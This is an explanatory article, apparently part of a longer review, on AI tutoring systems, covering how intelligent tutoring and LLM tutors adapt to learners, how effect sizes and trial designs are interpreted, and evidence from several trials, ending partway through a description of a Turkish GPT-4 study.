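# AI tutoring systems: evidence on personalised learning, and safeguards for privacy and harmful content

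## What an AI tutor is and how its effect on learning is measured

An AI tutor is software that teaches one learner at a time by explaining, questioning, giving feedback or choosing exercises in response to what that learner does. Work on such programs began in the late 1960s. The first type to reach schools, the intelligent tutoring system, uses hints and exercises that people wrote in advance and keeps an updated estimate of what the learner knows. Since 2023, most new AI tutors have run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can hold a conversation. Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023, was among the first LLM tutors in American schools.

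### One mistake, two tutors

Suppose a pupil solving −3x = 12 divides both sides by 3 instead of −3 and writes x = 4, when the answer is −4.

In an intelligent tutoring system, the pupil enters the solution line by line, and the program typically checks each line at once. If a pupil goes from −3x = 12 to x = 4, the program marks the new line wrong. If the designers foresaw this mistake, the program also shows a message they wrote for it, explaining that dividing by 3 leaves −x on the left, so the minus sign still has to be removed. Every pupil who makes the mistake sees the same message. A pupil who is still stuck can click for a hint, then for a more explicit one, and the last hint gives the correct line. The program also lowers its estimate of the pupil's skill with negative coefficients, often using a method called knowledge tracing, and later sets another problem that needs the same skill.

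*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes tutoring systems as having two loops. The outer loop chooses the next task, and the inner loop offers feedback and hints at each step of that task. Software that marks only the final answer has no inner loop, so VanLehn does not count it as an intelligent tutoring system. The main example is the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which gives an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row and treats any step it cannot recognise as an error. How specific the help is depends on what the designers chose to model. For example, a pupil who rounds 18.4565 to 18.45 may see a message about rounding, or only that the line is wrong.

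These programs were designed to be used alongside a teacher. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, by Koedinger and Aleven, describes courses in which pupils spend about 40 percent of the time on the software, with the teacher on hand, and the rest on other activities led by the teacher.

With an LLM tutor, the same pupil might type in a chat window that 12 divided by 3 is 4, so the answer must be right. The model composes a reply instead of selecting a prewritten one. It might agree about the division and ask the pupil to put 4 back into the original equation. The pupil gets −12 and remarks that the sign is wrong. The tutor asks what number is multiplying x, and the pupil notices the minus sign. A classmate who wrote x = 4 for another reason would have a different conversation. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) points out that older software can show a prewritten hint but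 cannot discuss with the pupil why the answer is wrong.

The LLM in this example is set up never to give the solution, whereas a general chatbot will usually solve the equation on request. Khanmigo is an answer-withholding tutor, meaning its developers set it up to give hints and questions before, or instead of, solutions.

The conversational design has its own drawbacks. No teacher has checked the reply before the pupil reads it. A chat window also has no sequence of exercises and no rule for when to move on, so developers often put the LLM inside an existing practice platform, as Khan Academy did. If the tutor waits for questions, it doesn't help pupils who don't ask any.

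### Human tutoring and the two-SD claim

Schools want AI tutors largely because human tutoring works and they cannot afford enough of it. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people, classes or schools to a treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 such trials and found that tutoring raised test scores by an average of 0.288 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of scores. A gain of 0.3 SD moves an average pupil ahead of about one in eight of their peers, which is a large effect by the standards of education research.

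Human tutoring is also expensive. Saga Education's daily maths tutoring in Chicago high schools, a well-studied programme, costs $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year, according to von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024). Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of a school programme with Khanmigo at about $15. At those prices, an AI tutor with a tenth of the effect would still produce far more learning per dollar, but that smaller effect would not be enough for a pupil who is years behind to catch up.

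A large school district could probably expect a smaller effect from human tutors than the average of 0.3 SD. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) covers 265 randomised trials, with an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among American programmes assessed with standardised tests, those for 400 to 999 students averaged 0.21 SD, and those for 1,000 or more averaged 0.16 SD. Larger programmes tended to have more students per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring. For an AI tutor that a whole district adopts, 0.16 SD seems the fairer comparison.

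People still cite a much larger estimate from 1984, when Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, wrote that tutoring could raise achievement by two SD, enough to lift an average student to the 98th percentile. He challenged educators to find an affordable method that came close. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted Khanmigo in a 2023 talk titled "The Two Sigma Solution" (sigma is the symbol for SD).

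Von Hippel re-examined Bloom's evidence, which came almost entirely from the dissertations of two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They ran small randomised experiments with pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8. One group had ordinary whole-class lessons. A second had whole-class lessons plus quizzes, corrective feedback and retests, a combination Bloom called mastery learning. A third had tutors instead of lessons. After three weeks, the tutored pupils were about two standard deviations ahead of the first group.

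But the topics were probability and cartography, which Anania and Burke chose because they were new to the pupils, and the final test covered only those topics. Effects tend to be larger on such narrow tests. A 1982 review that von Hippel cites found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and by 0.27 SD on broad standardised ones. The tutored pupils also took the quizzes and retests, which added about an hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning group took the same quizzes and retests without having tutors, and finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary classes. That leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutoring, part of which may be due to the tutors' special training.

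Nobody has replicated the result. None of the 96 studies in the 2020 version of the review by Nickow and colleagues reached two SD, and von Hippel's estimate for an intense, well-designed programme on a broad test is about a third of an SD. Estimates had been falling for some time. A 2011 review by VanLehn, summarised on the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* page, put human tutoring at 0.79 SD and software that guides each step at 0.76 SD. The similarity of these figures did much to improve the reputation of intelligent tutoring systems, but later pools of randomised trials show effects well below 0.79 SD for human tutors.

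### What 0.25 SD amounts to

To calculate an effect in standard deviations (SD), researchers subtract the comparison group's average score from the tutored group's and divide the difference by the SD of the scores. If the tutored pupils average 105 points, the comparison pupils average 100 and the SD is 20, the effect is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare results from tests with different scales.

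A gain is often easier to picture in percentiles. When scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, which means scoring higher than about 60 percent of pupils. The same gain moves a pupil from the 10th percentile only to about the 15th, because fewer pupils score near the edges of the curve.

The effect size also depends on which group's SD is used. Scores vary less within a remedial class than among pupils in general. If the SD within such a class is 12 points, the same five-point gain is 0.42 SD. Kraft and colleagues suspect that using the smaller SD inflates the results of some small, targeted programmes.

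Translating an effect into years of schooling is riskier. The calculation divides the effect by the progress pupils normally make in a year, which varies widely. Young children learn fast, and if they gain 1 SD a year, an effect of 0.25 SD equals a quarter of a year's learning. Von Hippel estimates that in middle and high school, 2 SD is roughly five years' learning, or 0.4 SD a year, so the same effect equals about seven months on a twelve-month calendar. In a school system where pupils gain only 0.2 SD a year, it equals a year and a quarter.

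| Normal progress in a year | 0.25 SD in years of schooling |
|---|---|
| 1.0 SD | 0.25 |
| 0.4 SD | about 0.6 |
| 0.2 SD | 1.25 |

The tutor is equally effective in every row. A press release's claim of "more than a year of learning" may partly reflect how little pupils in that place learn in a normal year.

### Being offered a tutor and using it

Many pupils who get access to an AI tutor rarely use it, so a trial can report two effects. The effect of assignment is the average difference in learning between pupils offered the tutor, whether or not they used it, and pupils not offered it. The effect of use is the estimated effect on pupils who used the tutor because they were offered it.

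In a hypothetical trial, offering pupils an AI tutor raises their scores by 0.10 SD on average, and 40 percent of them use it. If the other 60 percent gained nothing, the whole effect comes from the users, whose average gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 SD.

That division assumes that the offer changes scores only through use of the tutor, which can easily be untrue in schools. Suppose the pupils offered the tutor also get an extra practice period, and that this alone raises the non-users' scores by 0.05 SD. The non-users then contribute 0.03 SD to the overall average, which leaves 0.07 SD from the users, and their estimated gain falls to 0.175 SD. That figure still includes any effect the practice period had on them. Dividing by 0.40 also assumes that nobody in the comparison group uses the tutor. If 10 percent do, the divisor becomes 0.30, the difference in use between the groups.

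Comparing users with non-users directly does not isolate the tutor's effect, because pupils who choose to use a tutor are likely to be keener to begin with and would probably have pulled ahead anyway. For the same reason, an effect of 0.25 SD on willing users may not hold for the reluctant majority if a school makes them log in. Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. If opening the chat once is enough, nearly every pupil offered the tutor is a user, and the effect of offering it is almost the same as the effect of using it.

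Kraft and colleagues preferred effects of assignment where they could get them, reasoning that policymakers want to know what a programme will do as schools actually run it. A district deciding whether to buy licences wants to know this too, but a developer who wants to know whether the tutoring itself works will care more about the effect of use. For human tutoring, the choice used to matter little because nearly all the students in the early, smaller programmes took part, as Loeb and Robinson note in *Tutoring*. They expect it to matter much more for AI tutors, where take-up is often far lower.

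### Why 2,000 pupils can count as 227

Trials in schools often assign whole classes, since a teacher cannot easily run a lesson in which only half the pupils have the tutor. Pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and often a neighbourhood, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and each extra pupil from a class adds less information than the one before. Assigning whole classes therefore gives much less statistical information than assigning the same number of pupils individually.

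Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of pupils per class, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. With 50 classes of 40 pupils and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8. The 2,000 pupils therefore provide about as much information as 2,000 ÷ 8.8, or 227, pupils assigned individually.

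With 2,000 separately assigned pupils in two equal groups, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.09 SD either way, so an effect of 0.25 SD could be clearly distinguished from chance. If grouping by class reduces the sample to the equivalent of 227 pupils, the margin is about 0.26 SD, and the same effect could be chance. Analysts who ignore the classes will report the smaller margin when the larger one is correct.

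Adding classes improves a trial's precision more than adding pupils to each class. The same 2,000 pupils in 100 classes of 20 provide about as much information as 417 independent pupils. A test before the trial also helps, because researchers can use it to adjust for existing differences between classes. The key number in a school trial is still how many units the researchers assigned. In the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low, they assigned 53 grade-level groups across 18 schools. A study that gives the tutor to one class and not to another has only two units, so it cannot separate the tutor's effect from the teacher's, however many pupils are in each class.

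### Tests without AI

Researchers usually measure learning with an unassisted test, which pupils take without access to AI. Current models do school algebra easily, so a pupil who uses an AI tutor for homework can hand in perfect work without having learned anything. Even a large, well-run trial can measure the wrong thing if it scores work that pupils did with the tutor's help.

Practice scores and exam scores can move in opposite directions. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it.

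A test without AI shows whether a pupil can now solve −3x = 12, or notice when somebody else's solution has the wrong sign. Performance with AI leaves this open. Some may object that a test without AI is artificial because these pupils will have AI at hand for the rest of their lives. That is fair for some purposes, and an employer may care most about what a person can do with the tools available.

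Tests taken without the AI also differ in what they measure. A short quiz on the day's topic, straight after the lesson, favours whatever the tutor has just covered. A state exam months later tests whether pupils have retained what they learned and can apply it to unfamiliar questions. An effect of 0.3 SD is much harder to achieve on the exam than on the quiz, and much more valuable.

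## How AI tutors adapt to a learner, and whether the adapting helps

Developers use "personalised" to mean three different things: choosing the next exercise, responding to a particular mistake, and rewording a problem to suit the pupil's interests without changing the mathematics. If a pupil answers x = 4 to −3x = 12, for example, a tutor might set another equation with a negative coefficient before going on to fractions, point out the lost minus sign, or turn the equation into a word problem about football because the pupil likes football.

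A trial that compares an AI tutor with no tutor cannot show whether adapting to the learner helps, because the tutored pupils also get extra practice and quick marking. To isolate the effect of adapting, researchers have to give both groups the same tutor and switch the adapting off for one group. Few have done this, and most of them were studying how the tutor chooses exercises.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

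To choose exercises, a program needs an estimate of what the pupil can already do. Many intelligent tutoring systems use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s that treats each skill as something a pupil either has or lacks. For each skill it needs four numbers:

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Probability that the pupil has the skill before answering | 0.40 |
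| Slip | Probability of a wrong answer from a pupil who has the skill | 0.10 |
| Guess | Probability of a right answer from a pupil who lacks it | 0.20 |
| Learning rate | Probability that a pupil who lacks the skill picks it up from one exercise | 0.15 |

Of 100 pupils who fit these numbers, 40 have the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly while 4 slip. The other 60 lack it, and 12 of them guess correctly while 48 get it wrong. In total, 48 pupils answer correctly, and 36 of them have the skill. A right answer therefore raises the probability that a pupil has the skill from 0.40 to 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75. The program then adds 15 percent of the remaining 0.25 to allow for learning from the exercise itself, so the new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79.

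After a wrong answer, the first step gives 4 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.08. The learning step adds 0.92 × 0.15, which raises the estimate to about 0.22. This estimate becomes the prior for the next exercise.

A common rule lets the pupil move on once the estimate reaches 0.95. With these numbers, two right answers in a row are just enough, but a pupil who gets the first one wrong then needs three in a row. On a true/false item, where the guess probability is 0.50, one right answer raises the estimate only to 0.61. Some platforms skip the estimate and require three right answers in a row, a form of mastery progression that Oreopoulos and Low tested.

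The program's estimates are sound only if the skills are defined correctly. Someone has to decide whether "negative coefficients" is one skill or two, and if they get it wrong, the program will produce precise estimates of a skill that doesn't exist. The method also doesn't take into account how a pupil went wrong, so two pupils with different misconceptions but the same pattern of right and wrong answers get the same estimate.

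### What an LLM tutor has to go on

Most LLM tutors keep no such running estimate. The underlying model is the same for every pupil, and it adapts only to the text the platform sends along with the pupil's latest message. This text includes the developer's instructions and usually the conversation so far, so the tutor can refer back to the −12 the pupil got a minute ago. Some platforms also search the course materials for passages that resemble the question and add those, which helps the tutor stick to the teacher's notation. Others store a profile of the pupil's past errors or interests and add it to each new chat, at some risk to privacy.

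*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python tutor that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With each question, the model receives the current problem, its difficulty and a sample solution. Its instructions are to be brief, explain things as if to a middle-school student and never give direct answers.

Conversation is often poor evidence of what a pupil knows. A pupil who writes "OK, got it" may have understood, or may want the chat to end. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), which used simulated rather than real students, an LLM that read the tutoring conversations judged 81.3 percent of them successful, but the students solved a fresh problem afterwards in only about 42 percent of cases. A tutor that decides from the chat alone when to move on will probably often move on too early.

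LLMs also predict pupils' answers less well than programs designed for the job. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) compares a widely used LLM with deep knowledge tracing, a neural-network version of the method above. Even after extra training on the task, the LLM scored about 6 percent lower on a standard measure of how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. It made more errors early in a pupil's sequence of exercises, when a tutor has the least information. Research reviewed in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) finds that LLMs diagnose misconceptions better than simple baselines but worse than methods that model misconceptions explicitly. A hybrid looks like the sensible design, because combining an LLM with knowledge tracing beats knowledge tracing alone when working from dialogue.

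Even accurate information about the pupil may not change the tutor's reply. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 moments from sessions with an equation-solving tutor and asked three LLMs to suggest what a human helper should say next. They then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the pupil's wrong steps or the skills involved, and measured whether the suggestions changed by more than chance. Only one of the 15 tests found a significant change, in Llama3-70B's suggestions when the wrong steps were removed, and luck alone would produce about one such result. However, the pieces of information overlapped, so a model could sometimes have worked out the missing one from the others. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

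Few developers of AI tutors check whether adapting to the learner helps. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of LLM tutoring and found an explicit estimate of the learner's state in 20. In 14 of these, the tutor used the estimate to decide what to do. Only nine studies combined an estimate used this way with a teaching strategy and a measured result for the learner or the task.

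### The same tutor with two orders of exercises

The best test so far of adapting in an LLM tutor is a five-month Python course that Chung and colleagues ran in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All the students watched the same lectures and used the same chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or to a sequence in which an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem. Students in both groups usually had 15 problems per module, including at least two medium, two hard and two very hard ones.

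Ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed here. Beginners' code hardly ever works first time, and the platform made students keep trying until it did, so a record of right and wrong answers says very little. The algorithm counts attempts instead. An LLM reads the student's successive versions of the code and counts only those that change the logic, ignoring corrected typos and spacing. The algorithm expects this count to fall with practice:

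E_next = c + (E − c) × exp(−τ × (1.2 + d))

E is the number of serious attempts the student is expected to need on a standard problem, and c is the value E eventually settles at. The difficulty d runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), and τ is the student's learning speed. For a slow learner with E = 4, c = 1 and τ = 0.2, an easy problem lowers E to about 3.4 and a very hard one lowers it to about 2.3. Harder problems teach more in this formula because the team wrote that assumption in by hand.

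Nobody can observe c or τ directly, so the algorithm starts with candidate values from earlier students and gives more weight to those that fit the attempts it records. For each possible difficulty, it simulates the next ten problems, then picks the difficulty that best matches the student's expected progress. The target difficulty rises fast: if the slow learner always got problems at the target difficulty, they would see three easy problems, one medium and one hard before the first very hard one. A fast learner (τ = 0.5) would reach the first very hard problem after one easy and one medium.

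On a handwritten exam without devices, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher than the fixed-order group (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). The fixed-order group averaged about 32 out of 100, and the adaptive group scored three or four points more. The adaptive group's advantage was 0.215 SD among beginners but almost zero among students who already knew some Python. Beginners probably benefit more, though the difference between the two effects narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.066).

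The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Of the 277 left out, 154 were seniors, whose course started early and was about half over before the algorithm was working. Excluding them is reasonable, and the two study groups lost students at nearly the same rate. But when the seniors are included, the effect falls to about 0.115 SD and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

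#### Was it engagement?

Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement. The two groups completed the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on them and made more attempts. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, time on the platform accounted for essentially all of the gain.

The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, puts the difference at about three minutes per problem. That is roughly an hour of practice per module instead of half an hour or less, or about five extra hours over ten modules. The paper says the gains came without more instruction time, but that is true only of the lectures.

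The extra time may not reflect more engagement, either, because the adaptive group also got harder problems, which take longer whether or not the student enjoys them. In simulations based on pilot data, the algorithm's choices averaged 2.7 on the difficulty scale and the fixed order only 0.8, although the researchers say the gap was smaller in the trial itself. They argue that difficulty alone cannot explain the result, because harder problems did not significantly raise scores in their pilot study, which assigned difficulty at random. But that analysis included only 28 students and estimated a gain of 0.42 SD for each step up in difficulty, with a standard error of 0.36, so it could easily have missed a large effect. A better argument is that harder problems in the pilot mainly helped students with prior Python experience, whereas beginners gained most in the trial. Even so, a third group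 given equally hard problems in a fixed order would have provided much better evidence than either analysis.

It is also unclear how much the LLM contributed to the choice of problems. When the team removed features such as the quality of a student's chats from its simulations, the algorithm's average score for matching difficulty to the student fell only from 0.942 to 0.935. The trial did not include a simpler adaptive method for comparison. The team also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style (guided discovery, structured repetition or a friendly "learning buddy"), and exam results were about the same with all three.

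#### Six to nine months of schooling

The paper equates 0.15 SD with six to nine months of additional schooling, based on a World Bank benchmark under which students in high-performing school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. With von Hippel's figure of 0.4 SD a year, the same effect would be four and a half months.

Neither yearly figure describes progress in Python. Beginners can improve greatly in a few months on an exam that covers only what the course taught, so a small lead on that exam represents much less than half a year's work. Taken literally, the claim would mean that reordering the homework in a five-month course added more learning than five months of school. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". A safer claim is that the average student moved from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The students had also chosen to take the course,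 which could help their college applications, and many were highly motivated. Reluctant pupils might respond differently.

### Other trials that switched the adapting off

J-PAL's *Isolating the effects of personalization in a targeted instruction program in India* describes an earlier trial with a similar design, in which Andreas de Barros and Alejandro Ganimian worked with 1,528 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Rajasthan, all using the same learning software. One group could open only the exercises for their official grade, while the other got exercises matched to their performance. After nine months the average effect on maths was zero, but pupils who had started with low scores gained 0.22 SD. Grade-level exercises are of little use to a pupil who is years behind, while a pupil at grade level gets much the same work either way. Together with the result for beginners in Taipei, this finding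 suggests that adaptive ordering mostly helps students whom the standard sequence fits badly.

Chung and colleagues also list 31 earlier comparisons involving adaptive systems, most of them older than LLM tutors. Fourteen found a significant benefit, 12 did not, and the other five had mixed or conditional results. The results depend largely on what the adaptive system is compared with. When the comparison was problems in random order, about half of the trials that measured test scores found a clear gain, but teachers don't set problems at random. Four trials used an ascending or spiral order of difficulty as the comparison, and none found a significant gain in test scores. However, these trials had between 69 and 212 students, and even the largest had a margin of error of about 0.27 SD, so all four would probably have missed an effect like the one in Taipei.

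A tutor can also adapt when it steps in. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a November 2026 evidence review for the AI Hub for Education, describe an experiment by Rai and colleagues with 90 programming students at an American university. All the students used the same tutor, but some got hints when they seemed to be struggling, and others only when they asked. The researchers found no significant difference in learning, though with 90 students they could have missed a moderate one. Walker and colleagues call adaptive sequencing promising but say the evidence does not yet show which design features matter most.

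### Explanations and examples made for one pupil

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices practised and got different kinds of help after a mistake. Adding an LLM's explanation of the learner's specific error to a generic explanation produced no detectable gain in learning. This is surprising, because LLM tutors seem best suited to explaining each pupil's own mistakes. The generic explanation did not reliably beat simply showing the correct answer either, although participants rated explanations as more effective.

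A fourth version, in which the tutor asked questions until the learner had corrected the mistake, did better, and participants resolved 64 percent of their errors. The personalised explanation also responded to the individual error, so the difference probably arose because learners could skim an explanation but had to work through the correction themselves.

Pupils tend to like problems rewritten around their interests, but the effect on learning is uncertain. In a small classroom test, *EDUMATH* (2025) found that pupils did about equally well on ordinary word problems and LLM-written ones about topics they liked. At one school, where a teacher had surveyed 12 pupils about their interests, all but one preferred the customised problems. Similar scores on the two kinds of problem do not show whether pupils learned more from the customised ones, and 12 pupils are too few to settle that question.

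Results for personalised maths problems are mixed. *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) cites one study in which they improved elementary pupils' motivation and performance, and another in which seventh-graders did not find them very interesting or close to their interests. *One-Topic-Doesn't-Fit-All* (2025) reports that students understood English texts better when an LLM rewrote the texts to match the students' interests.

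Poorly rewritten problems may explain some of the disappointing results. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (Lan, 2026), an LLM adapted 600 homework problems to 20 interests. The most common faults were unrealistic situations and details that did not match students' experience. One round of automatic checking and revision removed many of these faults.

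### Why the older averages are larger

Reviews of intelligent tutoring systems report effects several times the size of the one in Taipei. VanLehn's 2011 review found an effect of 0.76 SD compared with no tutoring. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) pooled 50 evaluations, mostly against conventional classes, and found a median gain of 0.66 SD. Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and Charland's *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (2025) covered 28 school studies with 4,597 pupils and found generally positive effects, which were smaller when the comparison group used non-intelligent tutoring software.

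That drop is to be expected, because an intelligent tutoring system gives a pupil immediate marking, plenty of practice and hints as well as adaptation. Suppose the first three together are worth 0.30 SD and the adapting adds 0.10. The system would then show a gain of 0.40 SD over an ordinary lesson, but that figure, though correct, combines the effects of all four features. Measuring the adapting alone requires a comparison with software that already offers marking, practice and hints, where the gain would be 0.10 SD.

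As with human tutoring, the measured gain depends on the test. Kulik and Fletcher found much smaller gains on standardised tests than on tests that evaluators or teachers had written for the study. A state maths exam with 40 questions might include only four on what the tutor taught, so even a large gain on those four would barely raise the total score.

Results from large trials of complete courses are similarly modest. Two of the comparisons on Chung and colleagues' list come from a study of the Cognitive Tutor Algebra I course, which found mixed results among about 18,700 high school students and no significant effect among 6,800 younger pupils. Schools replaced their existing course with the whole Cognitive Tutor course, so these trials cannot show how much the adaptive software contributed.

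## Short experiments: learning with an AI tutor and being tested without it

In an experiment lasting an hour or two, researchers can control what students study, what help they get and when the test begins, whereas a year-long trial of a whole course has to allow for everything else that changes in a school. Some of these short experiments compare an AI tutor with another way of learning, such as a class, a human tutor or taking notes. Others compare ways of giving AI help, and their results seem to conflict on whether a tutor should hold back the answer.

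### One physics lesson at home, one in class

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a crossover experiment with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student was due to have one lesson with an AI tutor and one in class. In the first week, one group worked through a lesson at home with the tutor while the other attended class, and the groups swapped the following week. Students took a test before and after each lesson.

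The class was a demanding comparison because the instructors had refined it over years and students worked through the material together instead of listening to a lecture. The AI tutor followed the same teaching principles. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the team wrote detailed instructions for each lesson to keep the chatbot from reverting to ChatGPT's usual behaviour.

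The median score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. The AI lesson took a median of 49 minutes and the class about an hour, though students in a class can't stop as soon as they finish.

Kestin and colleagues reported that the AI tutor more than doubled the learning gain. They subtracted the whole sample's median pre-test score, 2.75, from each group's result, which gives a gain of 1.75 points for the AI tutor and 0.75 for the class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) uses their public data to compare each student's score with that student's own pre-test. The median gain is 1.58 points with the AI tutor and 1.21 in class, a difference of about 30 percent. The AI tutor's lead is still too large to be chance, but the doubling depends on how the gains are calculated.

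Of the 194 students, 122 have scores for both lessons, 52 have no score for the AI lesson, and 20 have none for the class. If the students who missed the AI lesson at home were less diligent, the AI average would be too high. But the AI tutor's lead, adjusted for pre-test scores, falls only from 0.69 to 0.61 points when just the students with both scores are counted, so the missing scores probably explain little of it.

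A bigger problem is that the lessons differed in more than whether a person or an AI taught them. Students using the AI tutor at home could set their own pace. Miller told the Harvard Gazette that the tutor's ability to suit both students who would be bored in class and those who would struggle to keep up was "probably the biggest thing". A good worksheet with worked solutions would also let students set their own pace, but no group had one. Novelty may have helped too, since each student had only one lesson with the AI tutor and students reported feeling more engaged and motivated by it. The tests covered only that lesson and came soon after it, so the lead may not have lasted. Kestin recommends using such a tutor to prepare students for class, not to replace class.

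### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones. In summer 2026 they recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, to practise for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test. Handshake AI, which funded the study, found the participants through its own platform and offered them $50 a session.

Each session began with a 27-question test in either maths or verbal reasoning, and everyone then spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. Each participant then spent an hour working with one of 13 AI tutors, talking to a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE. Afterwards, they took a second test with new questions. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with fairly short instructions and a panel of practice problems. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally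 or taught the test for at least five years.

People who only watched the videos gained 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and got used to the test. AI tutoring added 6.2 points to that, and human tutoring added 7.0. Six points is one or two more right answers out of 27, or about 0.3 standard deviations of the starting scores.

#### How an equivalence test works

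Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring are equivalent for GRE preparation. This is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, which may only mean that a study was too small to detect one. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found no significant difference between maths hints from ChatGPT and from human tutors. But their 274 participants were split into three groups, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 SD, so one kind of hint could have been considerably better than the other.

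In an equivalence test, researchers have to show that any difference is smaller than a margin they choose first, the largest difference they are willing to treat as unimportant. They run one test to rule out that AI tutoring is worse than human tutoring by the margin or more, and another to rule out that it is better by that much. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In StudentBench, the margin was 0.25 standard deviations of the learning gains, or 4.09 percentage points. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, with an interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more, so the result met the criterion for equivalence.

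The equivalence margin is generous. Human tutoring beat the videos by seven points, and an AI tutor could provide less than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. The interval is more informative because it rules out a shortfall of more than about 2.2 points, just under a third of the benefit of human tutoring.

That interval may be too narrow, though. Only nine human tutors taught each subject, and because many students shared a tutor or took both subjects, 102 of the 140 human-tutored sessions form a single linked cluster. After allowing for this, the test has 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information there is for estimating the error. Statistical approximations are unreliable with so few. Leaving out the 86 people who took both subjects raises the degrees of freedom to 7.44, and the result still holds.

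The results for each subject are less certain. In maths, AI tutoring was equivalent to human tutoring in the main analysis, but not in a simpler check that did not adjust for starting scores. In verbal reasoning, students with AI tutors gained 2.2 points less than those with human tutors, and the test did not establish equivalence.

#### What the AI tutors added

StudentBench had no group that worked through practice problems alone, so it cannot show how much the conversation with the AI tutor contributed. In maths, students who got more practice problems right also gained more, but students who are learning well would get more problems right anyway. The two tests matched question by question in topic, format and difficulty, and every tutor knew which questions the student had got wrong. Human tutors had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair, but the gains with both AI and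 human tutors would probably be smaller on a test of broader material.

The choice of model seems to make little difference. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points across the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects, and chance could easily produce that spread. The cheapest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about seven cents a session, and the researchers priced an hour with a human tutor at $75. For an adult who wants exam practice and cannot afford a human tutor, an AI tutor looks like a good substitute.

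### Notes against a chatbot

Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two passages of text by using a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. According to Walker and colleagues, the pupils understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone. Yet they preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more.

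A current model would explain the passages better than GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, but that might not change the result much. To take notes, a pupil has to decide what matters and put it into words, while a pupil with a chatbot can simply read another explanation. Pupils who took notes and used the chatbot also did well, so the chatbot does not seem to have done any harm, though it was a poor replacement for taking notes.

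### Plain GPT-4 against a version with hints

The best-known warning about AI tutors comes from a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Tech & Learning, an education technology magazine, reports that the students were in grades 9 to 11 and that the researchers registered their plan in advance. The trial had four 90-minute sessions over a semester. In each session, students practised maths that their teacher had already covered, then took an exam without notes, a textbook or AI.

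One group practised with only notes and a textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, plain GPT-4 in a chat window. The third had GPT Tutor, the same model with guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

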